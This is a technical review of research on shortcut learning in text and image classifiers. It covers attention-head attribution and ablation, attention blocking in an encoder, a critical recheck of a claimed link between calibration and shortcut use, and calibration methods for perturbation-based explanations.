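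Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.4 to an actor's name and 0.4 to a comma. If the dot product is 5 for the name and 0.1 for the comma, their HTA scores are 2.0 and 0.04. Attention weights alone, which Wang and colleagues used to rank suspect words, would not distinguish the two tokens. The sign of the HTA score also shows which label the name supported through that head.

The scores of all tokens add up to the head's direct contribution to the gap between the logits. They leave out indirect contributions, such as those made through heads in later layers. The vector $x_i$ also contains information from earlier tokens by the time a late head reads it, so a high score at the name's position might be partly due to the words before the name.

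Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients by measuring how well each method's scores separate shortcut names from random names. They used the AUC and Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their standard deviation. If shortcut names average 2.0 and random names 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, $d$ is 3. The AUC stops at 1 once the groups no longer overlap, while $d$ keeps growing with the distance between them. A larger distance makes it easier to set a threshold that will also work on new reviews.

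They conclude that HTA is effective in detecting shortcuts. However, their comparison is easier than a developer's search because it only compares names with other names. A method could separate the two kinds of name perfectly and still rank "awful" and "boring" above both in every review. Bastings and colleagues' precision measure would have detected this failure because it requires the planted token to outrank every other word.

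HTA takes much less computation than the other two methods. Once the heads are known, it needs only one run of the model, which produces the attention weights and vectors it uses. Integrated gradients needs a gradient computation for each step along its path. LIME has to classify many altered copies of each review; Eshuijs and colleagues give the number as 3,000 in the main text but 1,000 in the appendix. If path patching has to find the heads first, HTA takes more computation, but only once per model.

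### Switching heads off

Switching off the few heads that attend to the names reduced the accuracy drop from 30 points to 6, so the names must have acted largely through those heads. Attribution scores for words cannot provide this kind of causal evidence. Switching off the heads might also repair the classifier without retraining.

A smaller drop is an improvement only if ordinary accuracy stays high. A model that guessed at random would show no drop at all, because the name could not make it any worse. Even high ordinary accuracy is weak evidence that the heads served only the shortcut, because most heads in a transformer can be removed without a severe loss of performance, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

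Switching off random heads from the same layers gives a better idea of how specific an effect is, but one random set is not enough. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested a method that locates social bias in particular heads of two larger decoders, and compared the chosen heads with ten random sets per model. The share of biased answers after switching off random heads ranged from 0.641 to 1.000, so a single set could have made almost any result look good or bad. None of the sets that the method selected reliably reduced bias. One appeared to lower the rate by 0.127, but 31% of the model's answers could no longer be classified.

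A null result from switching off heads is also hard to interpret. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head in an image model that focused on text in the corner of 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Switching it off changed the diagnosis for 4.9% of those images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more suspect heads as well raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. They conclude that the model stores the shortcut redundantly. But the classifiers may not have used the text for their diagnoses. Muhumuza and Kalenzi showed only that the text attracted the head's attention, which moved when they painted over the text. Eshuijs and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by first measuring how much the names affected accuracy.

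### What would have to change for an encoder

Patching works in an encoder with little change. For example, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) copies the activations of selected neurons from AI-written texts into human-written ones to test whether those neurons are sufficient for an "AI" prediction. Copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary.

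HTA would need more adjustment for BERT. BERT classifies from the marker token at the start of the text, so the attention weights would have to come from that token instead of the last one. It also has a small nonlinear layer between the marker's vector and the logits, so no single fixed direction stands for "positive". Finally, BERT normalises the vectors after every attention step, while GPT-2 does so before, so a head's output in BERT does not simply add to the final vector and the formula would be less accurate.

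A bigger problem is that every token in BERT can attend to every other token. In GPT-2, swapping an actor's name leaves the vectors of all earlier words unchanged, but in BERT it can change every vector in the review. The name's vector can contain information from a later phrase such as "was dreadful", and the vector for "performance" can contain information from the name. If a head in a late layer then attends to "performance", HTA would attribute the name's effect to that word. Bastings and Filippova raise this objection to attention weights in general.

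### Where an encoder reads names

How far names spread depends on the model. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) measures this in Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder based on ModernBERT-large, a recent successor to BERT. Laya reads a text, a question and several possible answers, each with a short name and a one-sentence description. A marker token precedes each answer, and the model computes the answer's score from that marker.

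To test whether the model followed names or descriptions, Khan and colleagues paired each answer's name with another answer's description. For example, the name "billing" might come before a description of technical faults. On 951 questions, a version of Laya they had fine-tuned chose the answer with the right name 58.8% of the time and the one with the right description 33.1% of the time.

They then blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, which is more selective than switching off whole heads. The table shows results for the fine-tuned model on 320 questions, with layers numbered from 0 to 27.

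| Attention blocked | Followed the moved name | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its answer's name, layers 14–17 | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its answer's name, all layers | 3.8% | 90.6% |
| Marker to its answer's description, layers 14–17 | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Description to name, all layers | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| Marker to the text, all layers | 64.1% | 90.3% |

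The names acted almost entirely through direct attention from the markers, mostly in the middle of the network. They did not need to pass through the descriptions, although nothing in the architecture prevents that. Patching gave the same picture. Restoring the original vectors at the name tokens undid about 90% of the damage up to layer 15, but only 17% at layer 20 and none at layer 24, by which time the markers had already read the names. (These figures are for the two sets of answers that Khan and colleagues used to choose the layers. The pattern was similar on the other two.)

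In the last row of the table, blocking all direct attention from the markers to the text made no difference to accuracy. The model needs the text to choose the right answer 90% of the time, so information from the text must have reached the markers through other tokens, or through the two extra layers that Laya has after the encoder. An adaptation of HTA that scores words only by direct attention from the marker could therefore miss the words that mattered.

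Researchers could run a similar experiment on film reviews by planting the ActorCorr names in BERT's training data and blocking attention from the marker to the name. If accuracy still fell when the name contradicted the review, they could also block attention from the other words to the name. The difference between the two results would show how much of the name's effect passes through the other words.

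### Many heads instead of a few

In GPT-2, a few heads accounted for most of the effect. In Laya, switching off any single head reduced the share of answers that followed the name by at most 8.8 points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29% of the summed effect. On answer sets not used to choose the heads, switching off those ten lowered the share from 75.0% to 66.9%, while switching off ten random heads lowered it to 73.6%. Switching off 80 heads lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9%.

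A head's attention to the names was also almost uncorrelated with its importance (correlation 0.01 across all 448 heads). HTA might do better because it also accounts for what a head copies, but Khan and colleagues did not test it.

Chen and colleagues likewise found that the signal was spread over many heads in BERT and RoBERTa. They trained both models to recognise biased news sentences, masked the words that experts had marked as biased, and then restored the original outputs of up to 30 heads. Restoring more heads generally recovered more of the signal, but in RoBERTa-base with ordinary fine-tuning, restoring 30 heads recovered almost none of it. They suggest that compact circuits are harder to isolate in encoders because information flows in both directions.

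That explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study includes a decoder for comparison. The cues also differ. The words that experts marked are real evidence of bias, and a model may process them in more varied ways than a single planted name. In Laya, an answer's name is also usually good evidence, and the questions were all synthetic.

Names are often useful, so blocking them can hurt performance. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, leaving the model only the names, blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%. Heads that attend to actors' names could also have legitimate uses, such as identifying whom a reviewer is praising.

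Retraining was a gentler remedy, but it left the route in place. Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples with some of the names moved or replaced, and this version followed the wrong name on only 11.2% of the 320 questions. When they blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the share rose to 55.9%. The model still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them. Testing only its predictions would have suggested that the shortcut was almost gone.

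## Do well-calibrated classifiers rely less on shortcuts?

Using five models and eight datasets, Bihani and Rayz concluded that the better-calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts. This suggests that developers can't use a low calibration error in place of attribution scores and edited test sets to rule out shortcuts, although calibration is easy to measure because it requires only a model's confidence and the correct labels.

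The paper's claim that a low calibration error does not make a model reliable is correct and follows from how the measure works. Its own figures do not support its other claim, that better calibration goes together with more shortcut use.

### Why a shortcut can leave the calibration error at zero

Suppose every review in a dataset names one of two directors, and the name predicts whether the review is positive or negative 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only the name and always reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero. A second classifier that uses the whole review and is also right 90% of the time at 90% confidence has the same accuracy and ECE.

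The two classifiers differ only on new data. If the names match the labels in just half of the new reviews, the second classifier is unaffected, but the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50% while its confidence stays at 90%, so its ECE rises to 0.40.

The first classifier's ECE is zero on the original data because two errors cancel. When the name points to the correct label, the classifier is always right, so it is underconfident by 10 points. When the name misleads, it is always wrong and therefore overconfident by 90 points. ECE puts both groups in the same bin because they have the same confidence, and the errors average to zero because the first group is nine times as large.

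A classifier can also be poorly calibrated without using a shortcut. One that uses only words relevant to the label, but is right 85% of the time when its confidence is always 99%, has an ECE of 0.14.

Ordinary training can even favor a shortcut because it improves calibration. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis even though it isn't a sign of the disease. If 75% of the training patients with a drain have a collapsed lung and only 25% of those without a drain do, a model must give higher probabilities, on average, to patients with a drain to be calibrated for each group. On test data where drains and disease were unrelated, one of their classifiers overestimated the probability of disease for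 patients with a drain and underestimated it for those without.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) contains an example from text. It compares several models, including Laya, the encoder from the attention-blocking experiments above, which was the most accurate on ordinary inference pairs, at 96.0%. On 300 pairs from HANS, Laya and another model with under a billion parameters failed on one kind of pair, in which the hypothesis is a clause of the premise but does not follow from it (for example, "If the doctor called, the lawyer left" and "The doctor called"). They labelled only 16% to 21% of these pairs correctly, and their calibration error on the whole sample rose to about 0.18, compared with 0.025 to 0.087 for models with at least three billion parameters. The sample contained 86 of these pairs, and the smaller models would have looked better calibrated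 if it had contained fewer.

Older results for BERT fit the same pattern. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), Desai and Durrett trained BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested them on data from the same source as the training data and from a different source. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Training data | New data | BERT, same source | BERT, new data | RoBERTa, same source | RoBERTa, new data |
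|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | MNLI | 2.5 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Quora question pairs | Twitter paraphrases | 2.7 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| SWAG | HellaSwag | 2.5 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 11.9 |

Desai and Durrett concluded that pretrained models are well calibrated on data like their training data. BERT's calibration error on SNLI was only 2.5%, although SNLI is full of annotation artifacts. Calibration error increased most on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text, and where the examples exploit statistical biases in pretrained models. BERT's accuracy there was 34.5%, compared with 79.4% on SWAG. Shortcuts may not explain all of the increases, because the new data also differed in subject and difficulty. In the first row, part of the shortcut probably still worked, since negation predicts contradiction in both SNLI and MNLI.

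### How Bihani and Rayz measured reliance

Bihani and Rayz fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and BART (an encoder-decoder model) on eight datasets. Four were SST-2, the AG News articles, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable) and TREC (sorting questions by the kind of answer they require). The other four were collections of tweets labelled for emotion, hate speech, irony and sentiment, from a benchmark that Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2020) introduced in *TweetEval*.

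They called a prediction shortcut-cued if its three tokens with the highest integrated-gradients scores matched the LMI head of the predicted label, but did not specify how many of the three had to match. A full match was evidently not necessary, since they list only "!" and "awesome" as shortcuts in their example "This is awesome!"

$P_{sc}$ is the percentage of a model's predictions that are shortcut-cued. The second measure, the shortcut trade-off, divides the model's F1 score by this percentage:

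$$T_{sc} = \frac{F1}{P_{sc}}$$

F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A high $T_{sc}$ is supposed to indicate that a model performs well while using few shortcuts.

They also divided the shortcut-cued predictions into lexicon-cued ones, where the matching tokens include at least one content word, such as "awesome", and grammar-cued ones, where the tokens are all function words, punctuation or pieces of words. They consider grammar cues less likely to generalise because an exclamation mark, for example, can express anger as well as delight. Grammar-cued predictions were more common on the hate-speech and irony tweets, and lexicon-cued ones on AG News and SST-2.

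Dividing words into function words and content words does not separate shortcuts from genuine evidence. In TREC, the function words "who" and "where" are strong evidence that a question asks for a person or a place, while the content word "Spielberg" is a shortcut.

The division does help to show what ECE does not measure. DeBERTa had similar F1 scores on TREC and AG News (94.1 and 95.0) and similar calibration errors (0.03 and 0.01). But on TREC its predictions relied more on grammar cues and were often underconfident, while on AG News they relied more on content words and its confidence matched its accuracy. Bihani and Rayz overstate the problem, however, when they write that ECE does not penalise correct but underconfident predictions. If 95 of 100 predictions made at 70% confidence are right, the ECE is 0.25.

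### The claim checked against their figures

Bihani and Rayz base their conclusion on a relationship between ECE and $T_{sc}$. They also say that BERT and RoBERTa relied on more shortcuts but seemed better calibrated, while DeBERTa and BART relied on fewer but seemed worse calibrated. They don't report correlation coefficients, so the last two columns below give the rank correlation across the five models for each dataset, newly calculated from their published figures.

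| Dataset | Labels | $P_{sc}$ (%) | ECE | $P_{sc}$ with ECE | $T_{sc}$ with ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2 | 51–67 | 0.11–0.22 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 84–89 | 0.44–0.47 | −0.63 | 0.89 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 73–85 | 0.02–0.09 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hate | 2 | 92–95 | 0.36–0.48 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Emotion | 4 | 68–79 | 0.03–0.11 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Irony | 2 | 72–86 | 0.14–0.35 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
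| TREC | 6 | 85–97 | 0.02–0.39 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| AG News | 4 | 92–97 | 0.01 | – | – |

If better-calibrated models relied more on shortcuts, the correlations between $P_{sc}$ and ECE would be mostly negative. They are clearly negative only on CoLA and SST-2. Even those are weak evidence, because five models in random order would produce a correlation of −0.6 or lower about one time in six. On AG News, all five models had the same ECE after rounding, so the correlation can't be computed from the rounded values.

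The comparison between models does not match the results either. Averaged over the eight datasets, RoBERTa had the second-lowest $P_{sc}$ (80.4%) and DeBERTa the second-highest (82.8%), the reverse of what Bihani and Rayz describe. BERT did have the highest (84.4%) and BART the lowest (79.6%), but they differ by less than five points.

RoBERTa's published $P_{sc}$ of 84.52 on TREC may be a copying error, because it is identical to its SST-2 value and the other models range from 91 to 97 on TREC. Leaving RoBERTa out of the TREC comparison raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.80, which is further from the claim.

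### Models that had barely learned the task

The correlations with $T_{sc}$ are much stronger but have opposite signs on different datasets, probably because $T_{sc}$ contains F1. On Irony, BART and BERT had almost the same $P_{sc}$ (72.2% and 71.7%), but BART's $T_{sc}$ was 0.83 and BERT's was 0.55. Nearly all of the difference in $T_{sc}$ comes from how well the two models classified the tweets.

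Multiplying $P_{sc}$ by $T_{sc}$ recovers the F1 scores. On Irony, they are about 65 for DeBERTa, 60 for BART, 58 for ALBERT, 39 for BERT and 33 for RoBERTa. According to Barbieri and colleagues, the dataset's creators artificially balanced its two labels. On balanced data, a model that gives every tweet the same label has an F1 of 67 for that label and zero for the other, or 33 on average. If Bihani and Rayz averaged F1 over the labels, RoBERTa did no better than such a model.

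BERT and RoBERTa also had the two lowest expected calibration errors (ECE) on Irony, at 0.15 and 0.14. A model that has learned little tends to assign its predictions probabilities near 50%, which is accurate if it is right about half the time. Its low ECE therefore doesn't show that it is reliable or that it relies on shortcuts.

On Emotion, the recovered F1 scores are 77 for DeBERTa and 75 for BART, but only 44 for RoBERTa and 30 for BERT. Barbieri and colleagues reached 76 with RoBERTa on the same task. Bihani and Rayz probably trained too briefly for such small datasets. They ran at most three epochs in batches of 32, or about 270 updates on the 2,862 training tweets for Irony. They took several settings from Kim, Na and colleagues' *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), which used ten epochs and batches of 16.

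On the datasets with more than two labels, the models that had learned least had the *highest* calibration errors. On TREC, for example, BERT and RoBERTa had recovered F1 scores of 73 and 69 and errors of 0.39 and 0.11, while the other three models had F1 scores of at least 89 and errors of 0.05 or less. Low F1 therefore went with low ECE on Irony and with high ECE on Emotion and TREC. Since low F1 also lowers $T_{sc}$, this would produce the strong positive correlation on Irony and the strong negative correlations on Emotion and TREC even if shortcuts had no effect.

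### Calibration errors of almost one half

The SST-2 figures have a different problem. The recovered F1 scores, between 90 and 95, are normal for these models, but the calibration errors, between 0.44 and 0.47, are far higher than in two other studies. Kim and colleagues measured 0.041 for RoBERTa on SST-2, at an accuracy of 94.35%. Giovannotti (2022), in *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn-ABERS Predictors*, reports 0.04 to 0.07 for BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa on his own split of the same reviews.

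An ECE of 0.47 is hardly possible for such an accurate two-label classifier. The predicted label always has a probability of at least 50%, so even a model that gave every prediction this minimum and was right on 95% of sentences would have an ECE of only 0.45. To reach 0.47, it would also have to give very high probabilities to some of its wrong predictions.

A likely but unconfirmed explanation is that the calculation used the probability of the positive label as the confidence of every prediction. Suppose a model labels half of the sentences negative and is right 94% of the time at 94% confidence, so its true ECE is zero. For the sentences it labels negative, the probability of the positive label is 6%. Comparing this with the model's 94% accuracy gives a gap of 0.88 for half of the data, and so an ECE of 0.44.

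It is normal to use the positive label's probability as the score. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) does this for two SST-2 models, and so does Giovannotti, who compares it with the share of texts in each bin that are positive. Comparing it with accuracy would be a mistake. Bihani and Rayz use accuracy in their formula and do not specify which probability they took as confidence.

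Several other details fit this explanation:

- The problem can easily arise only with two labels, and all 20 of the two-label errors in their results are 0.11 or higher. Of the 20 errors for datasets with more labels, 19 are 0.11 or lower.
- On SST-2, the two models with the lowest F1 scores have errors of 0.44, the next two 0.45 and the best one 0.47. On Irony, the models are in exactly the same order by F1 and by ECE. The mistaken calculation would tend to give higher errors to more accurate and confident models.
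- Bihani and Rayz report that fine-tuning made calibration worse on SST-2. A model that starts near 50% confidence and 50% accuracy would have an error near zero under either calculation, but under the mistaken one the error would climb towards 0.5 as the model learned the task.

The high calibration errors on Hate could also be due to differences between its validation and test tweets, which Barbieri and colleagues note come from different periods and cover different topics. Models that were very confident but right on only about 60% of the test tweets would have errors above 0.3 whether or not they relied on shortcuts. This would fit Bihani and Rayz's explanation that shortcuts led to correct predictions on AG News and wrong ones on Hate.

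If the ECE values for the two-label datasets are wrong, the two clearly negative correlations between $P_{sc}$ and ECE, on CoLA and SST-2, are not evidence about calibration. That would leave only the correlations on Sentiment (−0.20), Emotion (0.10) and TREC (0.30).

### What counts as a shortcut-cued prediction

$P_{sc}$ is also a doubtful measure of shortcut use, because the LMI-head rule also counts words that are relevant to the task as shortcuts. A model's $P_{sc}$ could therefore rise because it learned the task better.

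Bihani and Rayz describe values above 50% as more than chance. A rule that checks three words and requires at least one match would have a 50% chance rate only if about 21% of the words in a typical text were in the head. They do not report the actual share.

Bihani and Rayz also applied the matching rule to each model before fine-tuning, when its classification layer would normally still have random weights, which gives something close to a baseline. Such a model has not learned which words go with which label, so its matches mostly reflect how common the head words are and which tokens the attribution method favours. For some models, particularly on CoLA, $P_{sc}$ was higher before fine-tuning than after it. An untrained classifier has no learned shortcuts to lose, so it is more plausible that a large part of $P_{sc}$ has nothing to do with the labels than that fine-tuning reduced shortcut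 learning, which is how Bihani and Rayz interpret the fall.

A better test of this question would use planted cues. Researchers could train many copies of a model with cues of different strengths, measure each copy's ECE on data where the cue predicts the label, and measure how much its accuracy drops when the cue is reversed. This drop in accuracy would replace $P_{sc}$ as the measure of reliance. All copies would need enough training to learn the task.

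### What temperature scaling leaves unchanged

Even a reliable correlation between ECE and shortcut use would be easy to disrupt, because developers can change a model's ECE without changing what it relies on. Because temperature scaling divides every logit by $T$, it also divides every gradient of a logit by $T$:

$$\nabla_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{z_c}{T}\right) = \frac{1}{T}\,\nabla_{x_i} z_c$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 reduces three words' logit attributions from 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6 to 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The ranking stays the same for gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The predicted labels don't change either, so the rule compares the same top words with the same LMI heads. $P_{sc}$, F1 and $T_{sc}$ therefore keep the same values while ECE changes. Desai and Durrett used temperature scaling to lower BERT's ECE on SNLI from 2.5% to 1.1%, and none of that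 improvement can have come from relying less on annotation artifacts.

The argument is less exact for attributions of probabilities. With two labels, where $p$ is the probability of the first,

$$\nabla_{x_i}\, p = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}\,\nabla_{x_i}(z_1 - z_2)$$

With two labels, the factor in front is the same for every word, so the gradient-norm ranking stays the same. With integrated gradients the factor varies along the path, as in the planted-shortcut tests, so a new temperature may reorder some words. With three or more labels, the temperature also changes how much each competing label contributes to the gradient, which can alter even the gradient-norm ranking. Bihani and Rayz say only that they used the gradient of "the prediction", which could mean either a logit or a probability. Either way, any change in ranking would come from how the scores are calculated, because the scaled model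 still computes the same logits from the same words.

A well-fitted temperature doesn't protect against a shortcut that stops working, either. Desai and Durrett fitted the temperature on data from the original source, which roughly halved BERT's ECE on MNLI, from 7.0% to 3.6%, but left it at almost 13% on HellaSwag.

Label smoothing trains a model to assign some probability to incorrect labels. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSwag from 11.9% to 2.1% but raised it on SNLI from 1.9% to 6.4%. Label smoothing lowers the model's confidence everywhere, which improves calibration where the model is often wrong and worsens it where the model is usually right. A low calibration error on difficult data can come from this lower confidence, so it does not show that the model stopped using a cue.

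### Calibration on several datasets at once

Calibration can provide some evidence about shortcuts if researchers measure it separately on datasets in which the shortcut has different strengths. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald et al., 2021) gives the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the features behind the prediction are associated with different rates of illness in the two hospitals, so the classifier may be relying on a shortcut. If each hospital contributed the same number of these patients, the pooled rate would be exactly 90%, and the classifier would appear well calibrated for them.

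Wald and colleagues call the separate datasets domains, and require calibration in each of them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\; E=e\,] = \alpha$$

for every domain $e$ and every probability $\alpha$ that the classifier $f$ gives there. Here $Y$ is 1 if the label is positive and 0 if not. A classifier that meets this condition is invariant, which means that a given output implies the same chance of a positive label in every domain. Conversely, they prove that one can turn any invariant classifier into one that is calibrated in every training domain by relabelling its outputs, without increasing its squared error.

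They then prove a stronger result for a simple case. Some features have the same relationship to the label everywhere, while the relationship of $d$ shortcut features varies by domain. All features follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and the classifier is linear with weights $w$. Calibration in every domain requires the ratio

$$\frac{w^\top \mu_i}{w^\top \Sigma_i\, w}$$

to be the same for every domain $i$. The numerator reflects how far apart the classifier's scores for the two labels are in that domain, and the denominator how much the scores vary within one label. Together they determine how strongly a given score counts as evidence. A shortcut feature with a nonzero weight normally changes this ratio from one domain to the next. With more than $2d$ domains, barring special coincidences between them, the only way to keep the ratio constant is to give every shortcut feature a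 weight of zero.

The number of domains needed is a serious obstacle for text. Ten shortcut features would require at least 21 domains, and a vocabulary can contain thousands of potential shortcuts. Wald and colleagues also assume unlimited data, and they present the theory more as motivation for their methods than as a full justification. Calibration across domains, like calibration on a single dataset, does not guarantee accuracy, so accuracy must be a separate requirement.

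Their most direct evidence comes from coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicted the label in the training domains, but the association was reversed in the test domain. They trained 100 models with each of three methods and measured ECE on held-out data from each training domain. The average of these errors correlated at −0.92 with accuracy in the test domain, so models that were better calibrated across the training domains tended to be more accurate after the reversal. Many people would expect this relationship, but it appeared in an experiment with a single strong cue and separate calibration measurements for each domain.

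They also tested BERT on toxic comments, grouping the comments into domains by the demographic groups they mention. Fine-tuning the top layers with a penalty for calibration error in each domain raised group accuracy from 63.7% to 80.4%. (The paper describes this measure as an average in one place and as worst-case performance in another.) But pooling all the comments and fitting a single increasing function from BERT's outputs to probabilities raised it to 77.0% without separate domains. Such a function can't reverse BERT's ranking of comments by toxicity. It mainly changes the threshold for counting a comment as toxic. So at least 13 of the 17 points gained are not evidence that BERT relied less on shortcuts.

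The method misses any cue that is equally strong in every domain, because such a cue does not worsen calibration in any of them. Comparing attribution scores between datasets has the same limitation.

### Correcting each group separately

When the shortcut is known, developers can calibrate the groups with and without it separately. Kina and Petersen adjust each patient's probability as if both groups had the same rate of disease. Suppose again that 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung. A patient with a drain and a predicted probability of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by that group's odds of 3 to 1 gives 3 to 1, or 75%. A patient with no drain and a predicted probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and dividing by that group's odds of 1 to 3 also gives 75%. The two results match because the rest of the image provided equally strong evidence for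 both patients.

They tested this on an ordinary image classifier and measured its AUC, which is how well it ranked patients with the disease above those without it. On images where the drain pointed to the wrong answer, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. On images where it pointed to the right answer, the AUC fell from nearly 1 to 0.73. The classifier had learned to recognise signs of the disease, but the drain had outweighed them. The test set contained only 100 images, though the figures are averages over ten training runs.

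Unlike temperature scaling, this correction treats the two groups differently, so it can change which label the model predicts and counteract a shortcut. The classifier still responds to the drain, and the correction subtracts the average effect of that response afterwards.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, found a similar benefit for prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should contain the correct one at a stated rate. With one threshold for all images, an ordinary model's sets contained the correct label for 89% of test images but only 51% of those in the worst group. Separate thresholds for each group closed most of this gap without changing the model. Training methods designed to protect the worst group made much less difference to how often its sets contained the correct label.

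These corrections require someone to identify the groups first, and Kina and Petersen's method also requires the group of every new input. If the groups depend on whether a film review contains a director's name, a text search would be enough. If they depend on writing style or the overlap between two sentences, developers would need another classifier or a numerical cutoff, and its mistakes would carry over into the corrected probabilities.

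## Does better calibration improve explanations?

Temperature scaling may change how clearly an attribution method shows a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, but it doesn't change the reliance itself. LIME and similar methods use the model's probabilities for altered inputs, so errors in those probabilities can distort the attribution scores.

### Recalibrated image classifiers

*Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022) compared explanations of five image classifiers before and after recalibration. Temperature scaling lowered the models' calibration errors from 0.07–0.20 to 0.02–0.05.

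The experiments covered two gradient methods (plain gradients and integrated gradients) and two that hide parts of the image. RISE hides random parts thousands of times and adds up the masks, weighting each by the model's score for the masked image. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the score as much as possible.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers blurred each image's pixels in order of importance and tracked the probability of the predicted label as a share of its starting value. A faithful ranking should make this probability fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve (the deletion area). Meaningful Perturbation had the smallest area before recalibration, followed by RISE, and these two methods also improved the most after it. Meaningful Perturbation's maps also became smoother and changed less when slight noise was added to the image.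 The gradient methods changed little, as expected, because temperature scaling leaves most gradient rankings intact.

The deletion area is a flawed measure here because recalibration changes both the ranking and the probabilities used to calculate the area. Suppose that blurring some pixels lowers the log-odds of the predicted label from 4 to 2. The probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88, or 90% of its starting value. At a temperature of 2, the same blurring lowers it from 0.88 to 0.73, or 83%. At a temperature of 8, it again falls to 90%. The deletion area can therefore be smallest at a moderate temperature even if the ranking never changes.

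Scafarto and colleagues found the smallest area for Meaningful Perturbation at the calibrated temperature, which could partly reflect this effect. Reassuringly, removing pixels in random order gave similar curves before and after recalibration, but random removal lowers the score more gradually than removing the most important pixels first. Testing both rankings on the same model would have been more conclusive.

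Some of Meaningful Perturbation's gain may also come from better tuning. The method balances the drop in probability against penalties for large or ragged masks. At 99% confidence, the probability hardly responds to small changes in the logits, so the penalties dominate. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence to 91% and makes the probability about four times as responsive. Reweighting the penalties might have had a similar effect. Scafarto and colleagues recommend calibration for cases where tuning isn't feasible.

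### How calibration error hides information

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) studied the problem more generally. They focused on LIME and Shapley values, which both query the model on inputs with some features removed. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's output when that feature is added back, averaged over every order in which the features could be added back one at a time.

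"Removing" a feature usually means replacing it with a fixed value, such as a black patch or a mask token, and models can respond strangely to the result. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor" but relabelled "healthy" after irrelevant parts were blacked out, although the tumor was still visible.

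Decker and colleagues measure the predictive power of a feature set $S$ by how much the model's average loss falls when it sees $S$ instead of an input with everything removed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Their first theorem divides predictive power into three parts:

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S)$$

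- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset)$ is the baseline bias, the distance between the true label frequencies and the model's output for an empty input.
- $I(f_S; Y)$ is the mutual information between the label and the model's output when only $S$ remains.
- $\mathrm{CE}(f_S)$ is the calibration error of those outputs. It uses the same kind of distance as the baseline bias, so its values are not comparable with ECE.

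The theorem holds because a classifier's average loss is its calibration error plus the uncertainty about the label that remains once the classifier's output is known. For an empty input, the loss is the baseline bias plus the full uncertainty about the label. Subtracting the first loss from the second gives the formula.

Half the reviews in a made-up set of film reviews are positive, and each contains one of two directors' names and one opinion word. When every word is masked, the model gives "positive" a probability of 70%, so the baseline bias is 0.087. The table shows what happens when only one word is left unmasked.

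| Word kept | Accuracy | Confidence | Information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name | 80% | 99% | 0.193 | 0.429 | −0.149 |
| Opinion word | 75% | 75% | 0.131 | 0 | 0.218 |

The name carries more information about the label than the other words do, but the model is so overconfident that its loss is higher with the name than with no words. A developer ranking the words by predictive power would therefore put the name, which is the shortcut, last. If the model were perfectly calibrated on every masked text, predictive power would equal information, and the name would rank first.

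The formula assumes that an empty input looks the same for every example, which is not always true for text. If a developer masks every word of an SNLI hypothesis, the number of mask tokens still reveals its length, which is related to the label.

### ReCalX

ReCalX, the correction that Decker and colleagues propose, fits a separate temperature for each level of removal:

1. Divide the possible levels, from no features removed to all of them, into ten equal bins.
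2. For each bin, take validation examples and remove random features at that level.
3. Fit the temperature that gives the lowest loss on these altered examples, using their correct labels.
4. When LIME or a Shapley method queries the model, apply the temperature for the share of features removed.

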